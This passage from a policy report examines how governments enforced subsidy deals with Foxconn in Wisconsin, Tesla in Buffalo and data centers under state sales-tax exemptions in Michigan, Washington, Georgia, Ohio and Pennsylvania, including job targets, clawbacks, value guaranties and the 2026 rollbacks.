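Foxconn still loses the use of the money. At 4% interest, a dollar returned after 12 years is worth about 62 cents today, so the make-up payments would effectively cost it about $17 million. It also bears the risk that the district will not have enough left over to repay it. The arrangement is sensible for the village, which needed cash in the years when it owed the most. But if the projections hold, future property taxes will repay the $44.8 million, so Foxconn is not paying that sum for breaking its promise, and the district will stay open longer than it otherwise would.

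The payments may also end more than 20 years early. Under Racine County's *Resolution No. 2023-59* (2023), they were to stop once the existing priority debt was repaid or covered. According to the village's 2025 report, they instead stop when the added value of Foxconn's site and the two neighboring areas reaches $2 billion. The village expected construction during 2025 to bring the total to almost $2.3 billion, mostly because of Microsoft.

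### Microsoft's agreement

Foxconn had an exclusive right to acquire the land in Areas II and III, next to its main site, for ten years after the village obtained each parcel. It could lose that right if it missed the $1.4 billion value and did not cure the breach, but a make-up payment would probably count as a cure. The village therefore needed Foxconn's consent to sell the land to anyone else, even though Foxconn had not built what it promised.

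Microsoft bought the first 315 acres for $50 million in 2023. Foxconn released its rights to the land and received the sale price, minus costs, as partial repayment of its $60 million advance. Later that year, Microsoft agreed to buy about 1,030 more acres, 630 of them from the village for $99.5 million. The county board approved the purchase unanimously (Duran, 2023, *Microsoft data center plans will move forward after Racine County approval*).

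As part of this second deal, the county resolution removed Foxconn's duties to build the screen factory, invest in it, and create or maintain jobs. It also canceled a $100 million local grant that Foxconn had little prospect of earning. The village would have paid the grant in ten yearly installments if Foxconn met its employment requirements. The local governments thus gave up promises that would have been hard to enforce but kept the one that produced money, Foxconn's guaranty of $1.4 billion in added value.

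Microsoft's contract is narrower than Foxconn's original one and easier to check. Microsoft Corporation signed it directly, not through a project company. Microsoft guarantees that its land and buildings in Areas II and III will have an assessed value of at least $1.4 billion by January 1, 2028, and it will pay the missing property tax if they do not. Unlike Foxconn's guaranty, this one is capped at $15 million a year. At the 2026 tax rate, $15 million covers a shortfall in value of about $960 million, so the village would lose the tax on any shortfall below roughly $440 million in assessed value.

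That now looks unlikely. The added value of the two areas had already reached about $1.06 billion by January 2025. The village put Microsoft's first phase at $3.3 billion and expected a second, costing $4 billion, to open in 2028. Microsoft is therefore promising much less than it plans to build. The guaranty costs Microsoft little and is useful to the village mainly if AI construction stops suddenly.

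The other main remedy lets the village or county buy back undeveloped land at the price Microsoft paid if the company fails to start at least four buildings by agreed dates. This prevents Microsoft from tying up a large site for years without using it, as Foxconn could. The right ends once the areas reach a guaranteed value of $3 billion and Microsoft has begun putting up buildings in Area II. Microsoft started its first building in August 2023, almost three years before the July 2026 deadline.

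The main terms in the county's resolution do not specify a number of jobs. Microsoft (2026) reported 379 full-time operational employees in June 2026 and expected about 800 employees and contractors after it completes its second data center. Microsoft can miss that forecast without paying anything. A value guaranty suits a data center better than a jobs target because a data center has much taxable property and few workers, but the guaranty gives local people no claim to the jobs.

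Microsoft also gets public money under the first deal, which lets it recover 42% of the property tax on the buildings it puts up, up to $5 million a year, according to Racine County's *Microsoft Data Center Campus*. The district must meet its other obligations first, so this incentive is also performance-based. The village projects that Microsoft will receive $115 million by 2039.

### The costs that no clause recovered

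Foxconn's supporters said from the start that taxpayers would pay only for results. The Village of Mount Pleasant's *Development Fact Sheet* listed as a myth the claim that the state was giving Foxconn $3 billion regardless of what it built. The village was right, because by the end of 2024 the state had awarded credits worth only about 2% of the $2.85 billion in the original contract, all under the replacement contract. The local grant was also conditional, and Foxconn never received it.

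The village and county's claim that current taxpayers were "not bearing any new burden" is harder to defend, because both had taken on debt that had to be repaid whether or not Foxconn built its factory. The guaranty, not the performance-based credits, protected residents from that debt. The state had also pledged to support 40% of the local borrowing, but this would only have shifted part of a loss to other Wisconsin taxpayers.

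The state had also promised road improvements around the site. The development agreement kept that work outside the tax district and barred any special charge to Foxconn for it, so the cost could not be recovered under any local clause when the promised factory was not built. In 2021, Evers put combined state and local infrastructure spending at "hundreds of millions of dollars".

By then, most property owners had sold to the village, which demolished their homes, WPR reported. Kelly Gallaher, a resident who became a leading critic, said the village had threatened to take her neighbors' land through eminent domain. The village paid owners for their property, but neither contract gave them a right to return or anything else if Foxconn abandoned the project. Some of that land is now a data center site, a use nobody had proposed when the owners were told to leave.

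The delay also costs money. The village bought land for a project that was supposed to be finished within about seven years, and the district still paid about $7.8 million in interest and finance charges in 2024. Schools and other public services will not get most of the tax on the new buildings until the district closes. The village expects it to close in 2039, but state law lets it stay open until 2049.

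Some of the spending proved useful, because the roads, pipes and cleared land helped attract Microsoft. Former state representative Gordon Hintz, a critic of the original deal, called the site "a valuable piece of land" with "a lot of overbuilt infrastructure." But the village owed that outcome to finding a second buyer during a boom in AI construction, not to its contract with Foxconn. Without that buyer, Foxconn would have owed around $15 million a year through 2047, or about $375 million in total at recent rates. Nobody knows whether it would have kept paying for an underused site for that long.

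The schedule exposed the village to much of this risk. The village had to acquire the land for the main site by August 2018, while Foxconn did not have to start building until January 2019 or reach the guaranteed value until 2023. If the village fell behind on roads and pipes that the factory needed, Foxconn's deadlines for construction, property value and jobs moved back by the same number of days. So when doubts about the factory grew, the village could not slow its spending without giving Foxconn more time.

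The village could have bought the land in stages, buying each parcel only after Foxconn finished a building on the previous one. This would have limited the debt and left more families in their homes. Foxconn would probably have objected, because it wanted a site large enough for its suppliers as well. Mount Pleasant was also competing for what looked like the biggest factory project in the country.

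## Tesla in Buffalo: the $41.2 million penalty for missed jobs

New York State spent $959 million to build and equip a solar panel plant in Buffalo, according to WSHU's *With Tesla contract under scrutiny, NY legislators call to fine carmaker*. A state-backed nonprofit leases the plant to Tesla for $1 a year. In return, Tesla has to meet targets for jobs and spending. For each year it misses them, it owes $41.2 million, though some reports give that figure as a maximum.

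Governor Andrew Cuomo's administration made the deal with Silevo, a solar company, in 2014. SolarCity absorbed Silevo, and Tesla bought SolarCity in 2016. Cuomo argued that the state's investment was safe because the state would own the factory, according to BTPM's *Musk critics push NY to close Buffalo factory* (2025). In 2018 state officials lowered the plant's estimated value by $884 million, more than nine-tenths of its cost.

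A factory fitted out for one company is usually worth much less to anyone else. The Research Foundation for SUNY's *Tenth Amendment to Amended and Restated Agreement for Research & Development Alliance* (2017) committed the state side to pay about $125 million for building work that Silevo had requested. The money came from the state side's budget for manufacturing equipment, which fell from an original $400 million to about $275 million. Silevo would buy and own the remaining equipment. The state therefore ended up with a more specialized building and less equipment that it could sell or move.

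### What counted as a job

Accounts of the original jobs promise differ. BTPM reports that it was 3,460 jobs across New York, including 1,460 "high tech" manufacturing jobs at the plant. Michigan Public (2015) reported that SolarCity's commitment in late 2015 was 500 jobs in the factory and 5,000 in the state. The deadlines ran from April 2018, when the state and Tesla declared the plant complete. Tesla then had two years to provide 1,460 jobs in Buffalo and ten years to provide 5,000 statewide, according to Teslarati's *Tesla under the gun to create jobs at Gigafactory 2 in Buffalo*.

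On April 30, 2020, when the two years ended, the plant had 473 full-time employees, according to Silevo's *Riverbend Annual Report, 2020* (2020). The company asked the state to instead consider March 7, the day the governor declared a pandemic emergency. The company counted 1,834 people at the plant that day, but only 474 were full-time Tesla employees. Another 984 were contractors, and 376 worked in a Panasonic operation in the same building.

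Empire State Development, the agency that later left the Atlantic Yards damages uncollected, gave Tesla another year. The Research Foundation for SUNY's *Eleventh Amendment to Amended and Restated Agreement for Research & Development Alliance* (2020) added the extension to the contract that July and defined who counted as an employee. The definition included contractors and people who worked for other companies at the plant, and two part-time workers could count as one full-time job. A full-time job meant 30 hours a week for the four weeks before the reporting date, so Tesla could meet a target with people it had hired a month earlier. Some Iowa contracts require fifty weeks a year.

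The amendment also let employees of Tesla and its affiliates anywhere in New York count toward the statewide target. It widened "manufacturing" to include research, testing, electric vehicle work and related administration, and it removed Triex, the solar module the factory was supposed to make, from the contract's title. One rule made the job count harder to inflate. If a company sharing the plant moved a job there from elsewhere in New York, the job generally didn't count unless it had been at risk or the company refilled the old position.

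The state delayed a job deadline again in 2021. At the end of that year Tesla had 1,619 full-time employees at the plant and avoided the penalty, according to The Buffalo News' *How Tesla built its Buffalo workforce beyond solar*. Hundreds of people there worked on self-driving software, many of them labeling data, a job that required only a high school diploma. The contract set no rules on pay or type of work. A year later the plant was making an average of 21 solar roofs a week instead of the planned 1,000, according to New York Times figures cited on PBS's *Connections with Evan Dawson*.

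The spending target was similarly easy to meet. Tesla had to spend about $5 billion in New York over ten years, but wages, raw materials and services all counted, so normal operating expenses would cover much of it. By the end of 2023 Tesla was more than $780 million ahead of schedule.

### The missed target in 2024

Tesla faced a new statewide job requirement from January 2024 and asked for a lower one that month. In Tesla's *Letter of intent*, which state officials also signed, the company pointed out that it had not negotiated the original contract. It also argued that limits on its car sales in New York could keep it from hiring enough people. State law generally prohibits carmakers from owning dealerships, and Tesla has special permission for only five. The letter, which was not binding, proposed a statewide target of 2,750 jobs for 2024 and 3,000 after that.

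Tesla then laid off 450 people in New York in April and May, which left it with 2,394. In July Hope Knight, the agency's chief executive, told Tesla that the state would not make the letter's changes because the company now seemed unable to meet even the lower targets. A second nonbinding letter raised the target to 2,900 but delayed the reporting date.

At the end of 2024, Tesla had 2,883 qualified employees in the state, 577 fewer than the 3,460 its contract required. It reported having more than 3,000 a month later. According to WSHU, Tesla said it had exceeded the figure of 2,750 in the first letter. Matthew Gorton, a spokesperson for the agency, acknowledged that the existing contract still applied. But he called the lower figures "the new consensus on the contract," even though both sides had agreed that the two letters were not binding.

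According to the first letter, the agency normally collects penalties only when a company falls below 85% of its target. For Tesla, that threshold was 2,941 jobs. The company fell 58 short, so the agency could have sought the penalty under its usual practice.

### Lower targets in exchange for rent and a supercomputer

Instead, the two sides kept negotiating. The table compares the existing contract with a draft from January 2025. Investigative Post reported the draft's penalty terms, and Teslarati summarized that reporting.

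| Term | Existing contract | January 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Lease ends | 2029 | 2034 |
| Yearly rent | $1 | $2 million, later $5 million |
| Jobs in New York | 3,460 | 3,000 |
| Jobs in Buffalo | 1,460 | 1,800 |
| Yearly penalty | $41.2 million | about $41 million, then $10 million after 2029 |
| Supercomputer | none required | $500 million |

Kevin Younis, the agency's chief operating officer, called this "a substantially enhanced commitment from them without additional state resources." But the improvements were smaller than they look. If Tesla paid $2 million a year from 2025 to 2029 and $5 million a year for the next five years, the rent would total $35 million, less than one year's penalty. Tesla said in February 2025 that it already had more than 2,000 people making chargers in the area, so the new Buffalo target would not have required any hiring.

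The penalty would also have become much weaker after 2029. The 2024 letter set it at about $3,333 per missing job and applied it only if Tesla fell below 85% of a target. In the letter's example, Tesla employs 2,500 people instead of 3,000 and pays $1,666,500. Employing another 500 people would cost many times that, so the penalty would give Tesla little reason to hire them.

The supercomputer was the state's main gain. Tesla planned to install a cluster called Dojo, built around chips it had designed, in about 100,000 square feet of the plant. Dojo would process data from Tesla's cars to improve its self-driving software. Under the 2024 letter, Tesla would spend $350 million on computing at the plant by the end of 2025 and another $150 million by the end of 2029. If it fell behind, its rent would double until it caught up. At the initial rent, falling behind on the $500 million commitment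 would cost Tesla an extra $2 million a year.

In August 2025 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, shut down Dojo in favor of Cortex, a supercomputer at the company's plant in Austin, Texas. Younis said Dojo had been "a big part" of the state's reason for extending the lease, according to WRVO's *NY talks over Tesla Buffalo plant sputter in ‘fits and starts’*. The state still wanted a computer in Buffalo and did not care whose chips it used. Younis thought Tesla would invest the same amount if it used another company's chips, but said poor communication had slowed the talks. If the draft had specified only an amount of computing or spending, a change of chips would have mattered less.

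Tesla has since said that it invested $350 million in supercomputers at the site, the amount the letter had set for the end of 2025. If that figure is right, the state got the first part of the computing investment without extending the lease. *No Free Ride for Elon Musk* (2026), by the Buffalo think tank Partnership for the Public Good, warned about the computer's use of power and water and asked for a requirement that the site run only on solar or wind power. The state has also become warier of such projects, and by August 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul had imposed a one-year moratorium on building data centers (Khalifeh, 2026, *NY subsidies for Rockland County data centers top $320M, report says*).

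### Where the lease and the penalty stand

Tesla reported 2,399 full-time employees at the Buffalo plant at the end of 2025 and another 1,060 elsewhere in New York, according to WAMC's *Controversial Tesla factory in Buffalo finally meets job requirements* (2026). The total of 3,459 was one short of the target, but a handful of part-time employees put the company over it. Tesla attributed the growth to a service center on Long Island, a warehouse in Buffalo, and showrooms in White Plains and Staten Island.

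A total that close to the target suggests that Tesla was hiring with the contract in mind. If so, the penalty influenced the company even though the state had never collected it. The result also weakens the argument for a lower target. In 2025 Tesla had offered to pay up to $5 million a year in rent if the state reduced the requirement to 2,900. If the state had agreed, Tesla would have had no contractual reason to fill the last 560 jobs.

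In February 2026 Knight said the state had not yet verified the figures and was still considering whether to seek a fine. No new lease or fine was publicly known by early December 2026. Tesla therefore still appears to be paying $1 a year under the old contract, which runs until the end of 2029 and keeps the $41.2 million penalty for future years.

### Whether the state should collect

One year's penalty of $41.2 million is only 4.3% of the $959 million the state spent, so Tesla would have to pay it for more than 23 years to return the whole sum. The penalty is still large for the shortfall in 2024, at about $71,000 for each of the 577 missing jobs. If the state had scaled it to the share of jobs missing, Tesla would have owed $6.9 million, which officials might have found easier to demand.

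The state's case for leniency is that it has already spent the money and now needs someone to use the factory. Knight said that no other use had "come forward that would replace this one" and that the plant supports 2,000 families. Cam Macdonald of the fiscally conservative Empire Center for Public Policy thinks the state has the power to seek the penalty, but wonders what it would have if Tesla paid and left. Tesla has other places to go. *Tesla's $10B solar factory could get 35 years of tax breaks* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Fort Bend County, Texas, approved up to 35 years of tax breaks for a $10 billion Tesla solar factory in October 2026.

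Still, a fine for 2024 would probably not lead Tesla to close the plant by itself, because Tesla would owe the money whether it stayed or left. The prospect of further fines is a stronger reason to leave, but Tesla can avoid those by keeping its current workforce. Unlike Greenland at Atlantic Yards, Tesla is not short of money. In mid-2025 outside shareholders held Tesla stock worth $893 billion, according to its *Form 10-K* (2025). The bigger risk is that a fine would damage Tesla's relationship with the state, which officials already find difficult.

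Micah Lasher, a Democratic state legislator, argued that fining Tesla was "essential for the state of New York to have any credibility" in enforcing other subsidy deals. New York has amended Tesla's contract a dozen times, and a company negotiating with the state today can reasonably expect the same treatment. When Wisconsin lowered Foxconn's job target, it also reduced the credits on offer, but New York had no future payments to cut.

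Magavern and Connor (2025) argue in *The Tesla Plant in Buffalo* that the state should invite competing proposals for the factory, with higher job targets and larger penalties. That would test Knight's claim that nobody else wants the factory. The state might receive only poor offers for a building it has already written down heavily, but it would at least know how much it stood to lose if Tesla left. The lease has three years left, so the state has time to seek proposals before Tesla's next request for an extension becomes urgent.

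John Kaehny of the watchdog group Reinvent Albany said the point of the deal was to create manufacturing jobs, "not subsidizing the sale and maintenance of Tesla vehicles." Tesla would presumably need showrooms and service centers in New York even without a free factory. If only the 2,399 jobs at the plant are counted, the state spent about $400,000 per job.

Buffalo has gained jobs, but it collects no property tax on the plant because the state owns it. Mayor Sean Ryan wants Tesla to make a payment in lieu of taxes to the city. The 2024 letter of intent did not include one.

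## State tax exemptions for data centers and their job conditions

Most states subsidize data centers by exempting their equipment from sales tax. Any company that meets the conditions in the law can usually claim the exemption, whereas New York negotiated with Tesla over a single factory. Thirty-eight states had some form of the exemption in May 2026, according to *Ohio calls time on data-center tax break after cost balloons* (Levy, 2026).

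States normally charge sales tax when a company buys servers, and a matching use tax when it buys them elsewhere and brings them in. The exemption removes both and can be easy to claim. The data center company Switch tells tenants at its campus near Grand Rapids, Michigan, that they don't need to apply. They mark a box on a state certificate, give it to the vendor and pay no sales tax.

The cost of the exemption recurs because servers need replacing much sooner than buildings. AI work can wear out some computing equipment in as little as three years, according to *Big tech is investing millions in data centers* (Hong, 2026). Hong cites an estimate by the Tax Foundation, a think tank, that a $5 billion data center could easily spend more than $1 billion a year on machinery and equipment. At Michigan's 6% tax rate, exempting $1 billion of purchases costs the state $60 million.

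Suppose a company buys $3 billion of servers in 2026 and replaces them every five years at the same price. The first set costs the state $180 million in lost tax. By 2050 the company will have bought five sets, and the state will have given up $900 million. The total will be higher if each new generation of chips costs more.

Forecasts based on past claims can therefore be badly wrong. In 2024 Ohio expected its exemption to cost $136 million in fiscal 2025. It actually cost nearly $1.6 billion, more than eleven times the estimate, up from $554 million the previous year. Texas's exemption cost $14.6 million in 2014–2015 and is projected to cost $3.3 billion in 2028–2029, according to *Data centers used to be a prize. States are having second thoughts* (Plautz and Tomich, 2026).

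A negotiated deal usually caps the subsidy, as Foxconn's first contract with Wisconsin did at $2.85 billion, and lists what the company has promised. When an exemption is open to every company that qualifies, officials may never decide whether a particular project is worth the money, so enforcement depends on someone checking the claims afterward. Some states do more at the start. Ohio's Tax Credit Authority approves each data center, and Virginia signs a memorandum of understanding with operators, according to the law firm Venable's June 2026 survey, *Data Center Tax Incentives Under Pressure as States Reassess Costs*.

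### Switch and Michigan's job targets

Michigan created its exemption in 2015 to attract Switch, a Nevada company that wanted to turn a pyramid-shaped building in Gaines Township into a data center. The announcement, GlobeNewswire's *Largest third-party data center in eastern U.S. to locate in Grand Rapids* (2015), stated that more than 1,000 IT professionals would work at the site. Bridge Michigan, a nonprofit news site, describes a promise of up to 500 Switch employees within a decade and another 500 jobs outside the company. The exemption law did not require Switch to create any of these jobs.

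Governor Rick Snyder had sought assurances on jobs, according to an account on Switch's website, and lawmakers added two targets. Under Michigan's *Use Tax Act*, the exemption would continue after January 1, 2022, only if the industry had created at least 400 jobs in the state since 2016, and after January 1, 2026, only if it had created at least 1,000. The count combined jobs at all qualifying data centers, their tenants and their contractors, and it included jobs "related" to the industry.

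If the industry missed a target, every company would lose the exemption, but none would repay what it had already saved. Industry-wide targets like these give any one company little reason to hire. Switch could have hired nobody and kept its tax break as long as others hired enough people, and a company that hired many workers could have lost the exemption because the others hired too few.

Switch made a more specific promise a few months later, when it sought a 15-year property tax exemption. It agreed to create 103 jobs by the end of 2021, all employed directly by Switch for at least 35 hours a week. It created 26, with average pay below $38,000 a year. *Michigan Renaissance Zone Act* (Messer, 2025), a state report, puts the number at 22 a year later, after subtracting 17 jobs that Switch had moved from elsewhere. By then Switch had invested $215 million, more than the required $151 million.

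The state amended the deal instead of penalizing Switch, allowing the company to count construction workers, vendors and other outside contractors, regardless of their hours. Bridge Michigan reports that the official job count then rose to 864, though little had changed at the site. A spokesperson for the state's economic development agency said the agency tries to help companies meet their goals. Switch's spokesman, John Truscott, blamed the pandemic for the shortfall and said the state had asked for the new definition to match the one in the exemption law. The agency agreed that the change made the definitions match but said Switch had requested it.

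Truscott later said that Switch itself employed 148 people full-time at the site, more than the original target. Switch might have met the target if the state had given it more time, as New York gave Tesla, and the state could have kept its rule that Switch hire the workers itself. Much less money was also at stake than in Buffalo. Switch saved $2 million in sales and use tax in 2022, and the state had estimated the property-tax break at $1.1 million a year.

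Michigan added a third set of conditions in 2024, when it extended its sales-tax exemption to "enterprise" data centers, which companies such as Google or Microsoft build for their own use. The older exemption covers "colocation" centers like Switch's, which rent space to other firms.

| | 2015 sales-tax exemption | Switch's property-tax deal | 2024 sales-tax exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs required | 400 by 2022 and 1,000 by 2026, across the industry | 103 by the end of 2021 | 30 for each certified data center |
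| Whose jobs count | data centers, tenants and contractors | Switch's own, then outside workers too | the company's and its affiliates' |
| If the target is missed | exemption ends for everyone | the state changed the definition | company repays its savings with interest |

### Who checked the numbers

Switch's 26 jobs fell short of the 103 in the property-tax deal, but the exemption law had no target for Switch alone. Critics of the exemption sometimes treat the 26 jobs as a failure to meet that law's targets. Kim and Anwar (2025) do this in *Michigan Offers Handouts for Data Centers Promising Jobs. Will Those Jobs Come?*, and they also object that no state audit had verified the required job growth.

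Two days after their article appeared, the state reported that the industry had passed the 2026 target. Local economic development corporations had counted 2,972 jobs created since 2016, according to the *Qualified Data Centers Jobs Creation Report* (Messer, 2025), a memo to the governor and legislative leaders. The exemption will therefore continue through 2050.

The state did the check the law required, but the check was weak. The organizations that gathered and verified the figures exist to attract business to their areas. The memo gives only a total, without naming employers or separating permanent staff from contractors. If the local corporations counted jobs as broadly as Switch's amended deal did, Switch's 864 jobs alone would have been more than twice the 400 the whole industry needed by 2022.

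The 2024 exemption is stricter. To qualify, a company must invest at least $250 million and create 30 jobs that pay at least 150% of the regional median wage. It must also obtain clean energy equal to 90% of its forecast electricity use and file yearly reports that the state can audit. It has up to six years to meet the criteria. If the state revokes the company's certificate within ten years of issuing it, the company must repay all the tax it saved, plus interest. After ten years, the state can reduce the repayment, but not below half of the tax saved.

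The clawback is strong, but the job requirement it enforces is small. Kim and Anwar estimate that the data center planned for Saline Township, part of OpenAI's Stargate project, could save as much as $420 million in sales and use tax. At that amount, with only the 30 required jobs, Michigan would give up $14 million per job without any breach. Representative Joey Andrews, who sponsored the law, told Bridge Michigan that lawmakers had dropped the idea that data centers create many jobs, and that the real benefit was property tax. The law therefore bars other property-tax breaks unless the affected local governments approve them. Gardner (2026), in *Massive data center wins local tax break*, reports that Saline Township approved one in July 2026 for a fraction of the amount the company wanted.

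The certificate holder must also repay exemptions that its affiliates and builders claimed. A company therefore can't escape the debt by buying equipment through a related firm, but the state may still have trouble collecting if the holder is a project company with few assets. Residents will also find it hard to check compliance, because the law forbids the state fund that receives the reports from releasing information that could identify a particular data center.

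### Secret job figures in Washington State

Washington passed its exemption in 2010 to bring data centers to rural counties. The Seattle Times and ProPublica investigated it in 2024 and found that lawmakers had soon begun weakening the job requirement. The first law required each data center to create at least 35 permanent jobs. A month later, a second law changed the minimum to 35 jobs or three per 20,000 square feet, whichever was less, so a 100,000-square-foot building needed only 15. Companies could count security and maintenance contractors, and a building's owner and its tenants could each use the same jobs to claim the exemption.

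In 2015 lawmakers added a different measure of success that let the exemption continue as long as data centers added any revenue to rural property tax rolls. Matt Gardner of the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy called this "almost a meaningless standard" because practically any building adds some value.

Washington's revenue department cannot publish the number of jobs at each data center, because state law treats it as confidential taxpayer information. In its 2022 report, the department attributed 108,320 jobs to the 22 companies that used the state's data center tax exemption. That figure included all of Microsoft's 70,379 employees in the state. When reporters asked Microsoft, the company said 417 people worked in its Washington data centers. Microsoft saved nearly $68.4 million in tax in 2023, or about $164,000 for each of those jobs.

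The state has published one audit of the exemption, in 2017. The auditors found that the data centers then using it could meet the law's requirements with as few as 260 jobs in total, and that it was too early to tell whether they would. State officials canceled a review planned for 2023 and said the next one might not happen until 2034. The legislative auditor said his office did not have enough staff to review every tax break.

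Data centers bring benefits beyond their few permanent jobs. A local electricians' union said data centers in central and northeastern Washington employed more than 500 electricians and supported several hundred apprentices. Since 2022, new projects have had to use contractors with labor agreements, so building unions supported extending the exemption. Data centers also account for more than a quarter of Grant County's tax base and have helped the farming town of Quincy pay for an $80 million high school.

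Secrecy makes it hard to measure how often states take money back from companies that miss their targets. Washington's revenue department told reporters that it had reviewed hiring by 26 recipients, but it would not name them or say whether any had fallen short. State Senator Bob Hasegawa has tried to add clawbacks to various Washington tax breaks, with little success.

Michigan publishes more about its property-tax zones, but the reports are of limited use for counting penalties because the state drops revoked awards from later editions. The report for 2022, published in July 2025, lists 11 active zones in Switch's category, five of which have no current job figure. Of the six that reported, Switch and the battery maker XALT had created fewer jobs than projected, and both still had their zones at the end of 2022.

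### Whether the data centers would have come anyway

Washington's 2017 audit found that data centers had raised property tax revenue in two rural counties by $17.7 million, while the exemption had cost those counties $12.1 million in local sales tax. The audit did not determine whether the companies came because of the exemption. If they did, the counties gained a net $5.6 million, but if they would have come anyway, the counties gave up $12.1 million they could have collected.

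Researchers at the University of Georgia estimated that 70% of data center projects in their state would probably have come without state incentives, according to AJC's *Data centers promise tax gains for Georgia. But are they delivering?*. Georgia's exemption for large data centers waived nearly $433 million in 2025. If the projects that would have come anyway received 70% of that, or about $303 million, the projects that came because of the exemption received about $130 million. Those projects would have to bring in more than three times what they saved in tax for the state to break even.

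These estimates compare what happened with what would have happened under a different tax law, which nobody can observe. Companies know more about their own plans than researchers do, but they also have a reason to call the exemption decisive. The 30% figure is a share of projects rather than investment, so if the projects that needed the exemption included the largest campuses, Georgia got more for its money than the calculation suggests. The exemption's effect also depends on neighboring states, since a company might accept Georgia's sales tax if Tennessee and Alabama charged sales tax too.

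The university later issued a revised report that lowered its projections of jobs and economic impact. The original had found that the exemption costs the state more tax than it brings in. But the study also found that a typical campus near Atlanta generates about 4.8 times as much local tax as local governments waive, so a town can gain revenue from an exemption that loses money for the state. Christopher Kimm, an executive at the data center company Equinix, called this "a tax sourcing question," because revenue moves from the state's sales tax to local property tax.

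AJC also cites a 2018 W.E. Upjohn Institute study, which estimated that companies receiving incentives would have made the same choice without them 75% to 98% of the time. That estimate covers business incentives in general, and data centers may respond more strongly to them because they spend so much on taxable equipment and need few local workers.

Some companies have acted as if the tax mattered. In 2009 Microsoft said it was moving servers out of Washington because of "local tax laws." When Washington's exemption briefly lapsed in 2011 and 2012, several firms built or expanded in Oregon, which has no sales tax. Steve DelBianco of the industry group NetChoice told Bridge Michigan that companies read the lack of an exemption as a sign that "we're not wanted, we won't come." Raul Martynek, who runs the data center developer DataBank, told AJC much the same.

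Bridge Michigan reports that the biggest tech companies have chosen to build only in states with significant tax breaks, but this is weak evidence that the breaks attracted them. Because 38 states have one, a company can find cheap power, land and an exemption in the same place. Companies have also built data centers in Silicon Valley, although California offers no such tax break. Greg LeRoy of Good Jobs First, which opposes most of these subsidies, calls tax breaks "pocket lint" next to the cost of electricity. He is probably too dismissive of an exemption worth $60 million a year, but his claim is plausible for places with unusually cheap power, such as central Washington.

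Even when an exemption attracts a data center, the gain in jobs may be small. Hong describes a Georgia Tech study that found local employment rose about 3.5% and wages 5% after a data center opened, while electricity prices rose about 5%. Researchers at Brookings found no effect on wages and concluded that subsidies may matter most in attracting the facilities that add the fewest jobs.

### The 2026 rollbacks

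Plautz and Tomich report that by late April 2026, lawmakers in at least 28 of the 38 states with incentives had introduced bills to end or shrink them. Far fewer became law. Arizona's legislature did not pass a repeal that its governor wanted. In Indiana, the state senate voted to make data centers give local governments 1% of what they saved on equipment and electricity. After industry lobbying, the final law covered only the electricity savings.

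Washington made the most targeted change. From July 1, 2026, the state no longer exempts replacement servers, though new data centers can still qualify. This removes the exemption's recurring cost, and an operator with a finished building is less likely to leave than one still choosing a site. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, objects that operators replace equipment every three to five years and will now pay more to install better machines, and that changing the rules midway makes a state less attractive for long-term investment.

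Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, announced in May 2026 that the state would stop considering new applications for its data center tax exemption while lawmakers studied the industry. DeWine still supports data centers and considers the roughly $37 billion invested in 2024 and 2025 worthwhile. Business groups and unions warned that Ohio could lose projects. The pause does little to reduce the exemption's cost of about $1.6 billion a year, because data centers that already have the exemption can keep using it. Illinois paused new agreements in July. In Virginia, where the exemption also costs about $1.6 billion a year, the two legislative chambers were still arguing over it in June.

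Michigan legislators have also proposed repeal. Representative Erin Byrnes co-sponsored a bipartisan package to undo the 2024 law, according to States Newsroom's *Data center tax breaks are on the chopping block in some states* (2026). *Michigan Data Center Tax Breaks Could Be Repealed Under New State Legislation* (Ford, 2026) reports that in September, State Senator Jim Runestad was planning another repeal bill.

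A state can usually repeal an exemption for future purchases, but a signed agreement may protect a company that already has the exemption. Venable advises companies with pending applications to consider finalizing them before a new law takes effect.

### Pennsylvania's conditions

Pennsylvania has used its exemption to demand more from developers. In May 2026 Governor Josh Shapiro published the Governor's Responsible Infrastructure Development (GRID) standards, which cover energy costs, transparency and community engagement, workforce and economic development, and environmental protection. At first they applied only to developers that wanted state support, such as faster permits or tax incentives, according to Power Magazine. In June the state House passed a bill to make GRID certification a legal condition of the sales-tax exemption, but it stalled in the Senate.

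Shapiro then issued an executive order on August 18 that directs the revenue department to require new applicants for the exemption to comply with GRID, according to Morgan Lewis' *Governor Shapiro Issues Executive Order Imposing New Requirements for Data Centers* (2026). The order also seeks to make data centers pay for all the grid upgrades they need. The tax condition covers new applications, so it does not apply to companies that already have the exemption.

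Accounts of the order differ on whether a developer can build without accepting GRID. The governor's office says the order directs the environmental agency to review permits only for developers that have local approval and have made "a legally binding commitment" to the standards (Commonwealth of Pennsylvania, 2026). Meyer (2026) reports in Spotlight PA that, under the order, the state asks developers to sign an agreement in exchange for benefits. Morgan Lewis describes two permit tracks for data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, so a developer that refuses to sign may still be able to get a permit. The order also bans nondisclosure agreements for data center projects.

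A developer that accepts the standards signs a consent order, an agreement that a regulator can enforce, and could face penalties for breaking it, according to WHYY's *Pennsylvania Gov. Shapiro signs wide-ranging executive order reining in data center development*. A developer that refuses would go without the exemption and pay Pennsylvania's 6% sales tax, which is $60 million on each $1 billion of equipment. That gives the state considerable leverage over any company that plans to replace its servers every few years.

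The order is less secure than a law. A later governor could withdraw it, and a developer might argue in court that the governor cannot add conditions that the legislature did not put in the exemption.

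## Lancaster, Pennsylvania: a community benefits agreement for AI data centers

Nine months before Governor Shapiro's order, the city of Lancaster, Pennsylvania, agreed on its own conditions for two data center campuses. The developers, Chirisa Technology Parks and Machine Investment Group, plan three buildings on former printing plant sites at 216 Greenfield Road and 1375 Harrisburg Pike. Chirisa puts the total investment at more than $10 billion, according to MyChesCo's *Lancaster AI Hub Reports $80 Million Economic Boost, Thousands of Jobs Projected*. The first tenant, the AI cloud company CoreWeave, announced a $6 billion facility in Lancaster in July 2025. It would start at about 100 megawatts and could grow to 300, according to ENR's *Turner-Wohlsen JV Will Build $6B Pennsylvania Data Center for Startup CoreWeave*.

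The city council approved the resulting 20-year CBA in November 2025. When the Federation of American Scientists searched for data center CBAs in 2026, this was the only fully executed, publicly posted one it knew of.

### What the city could have refused

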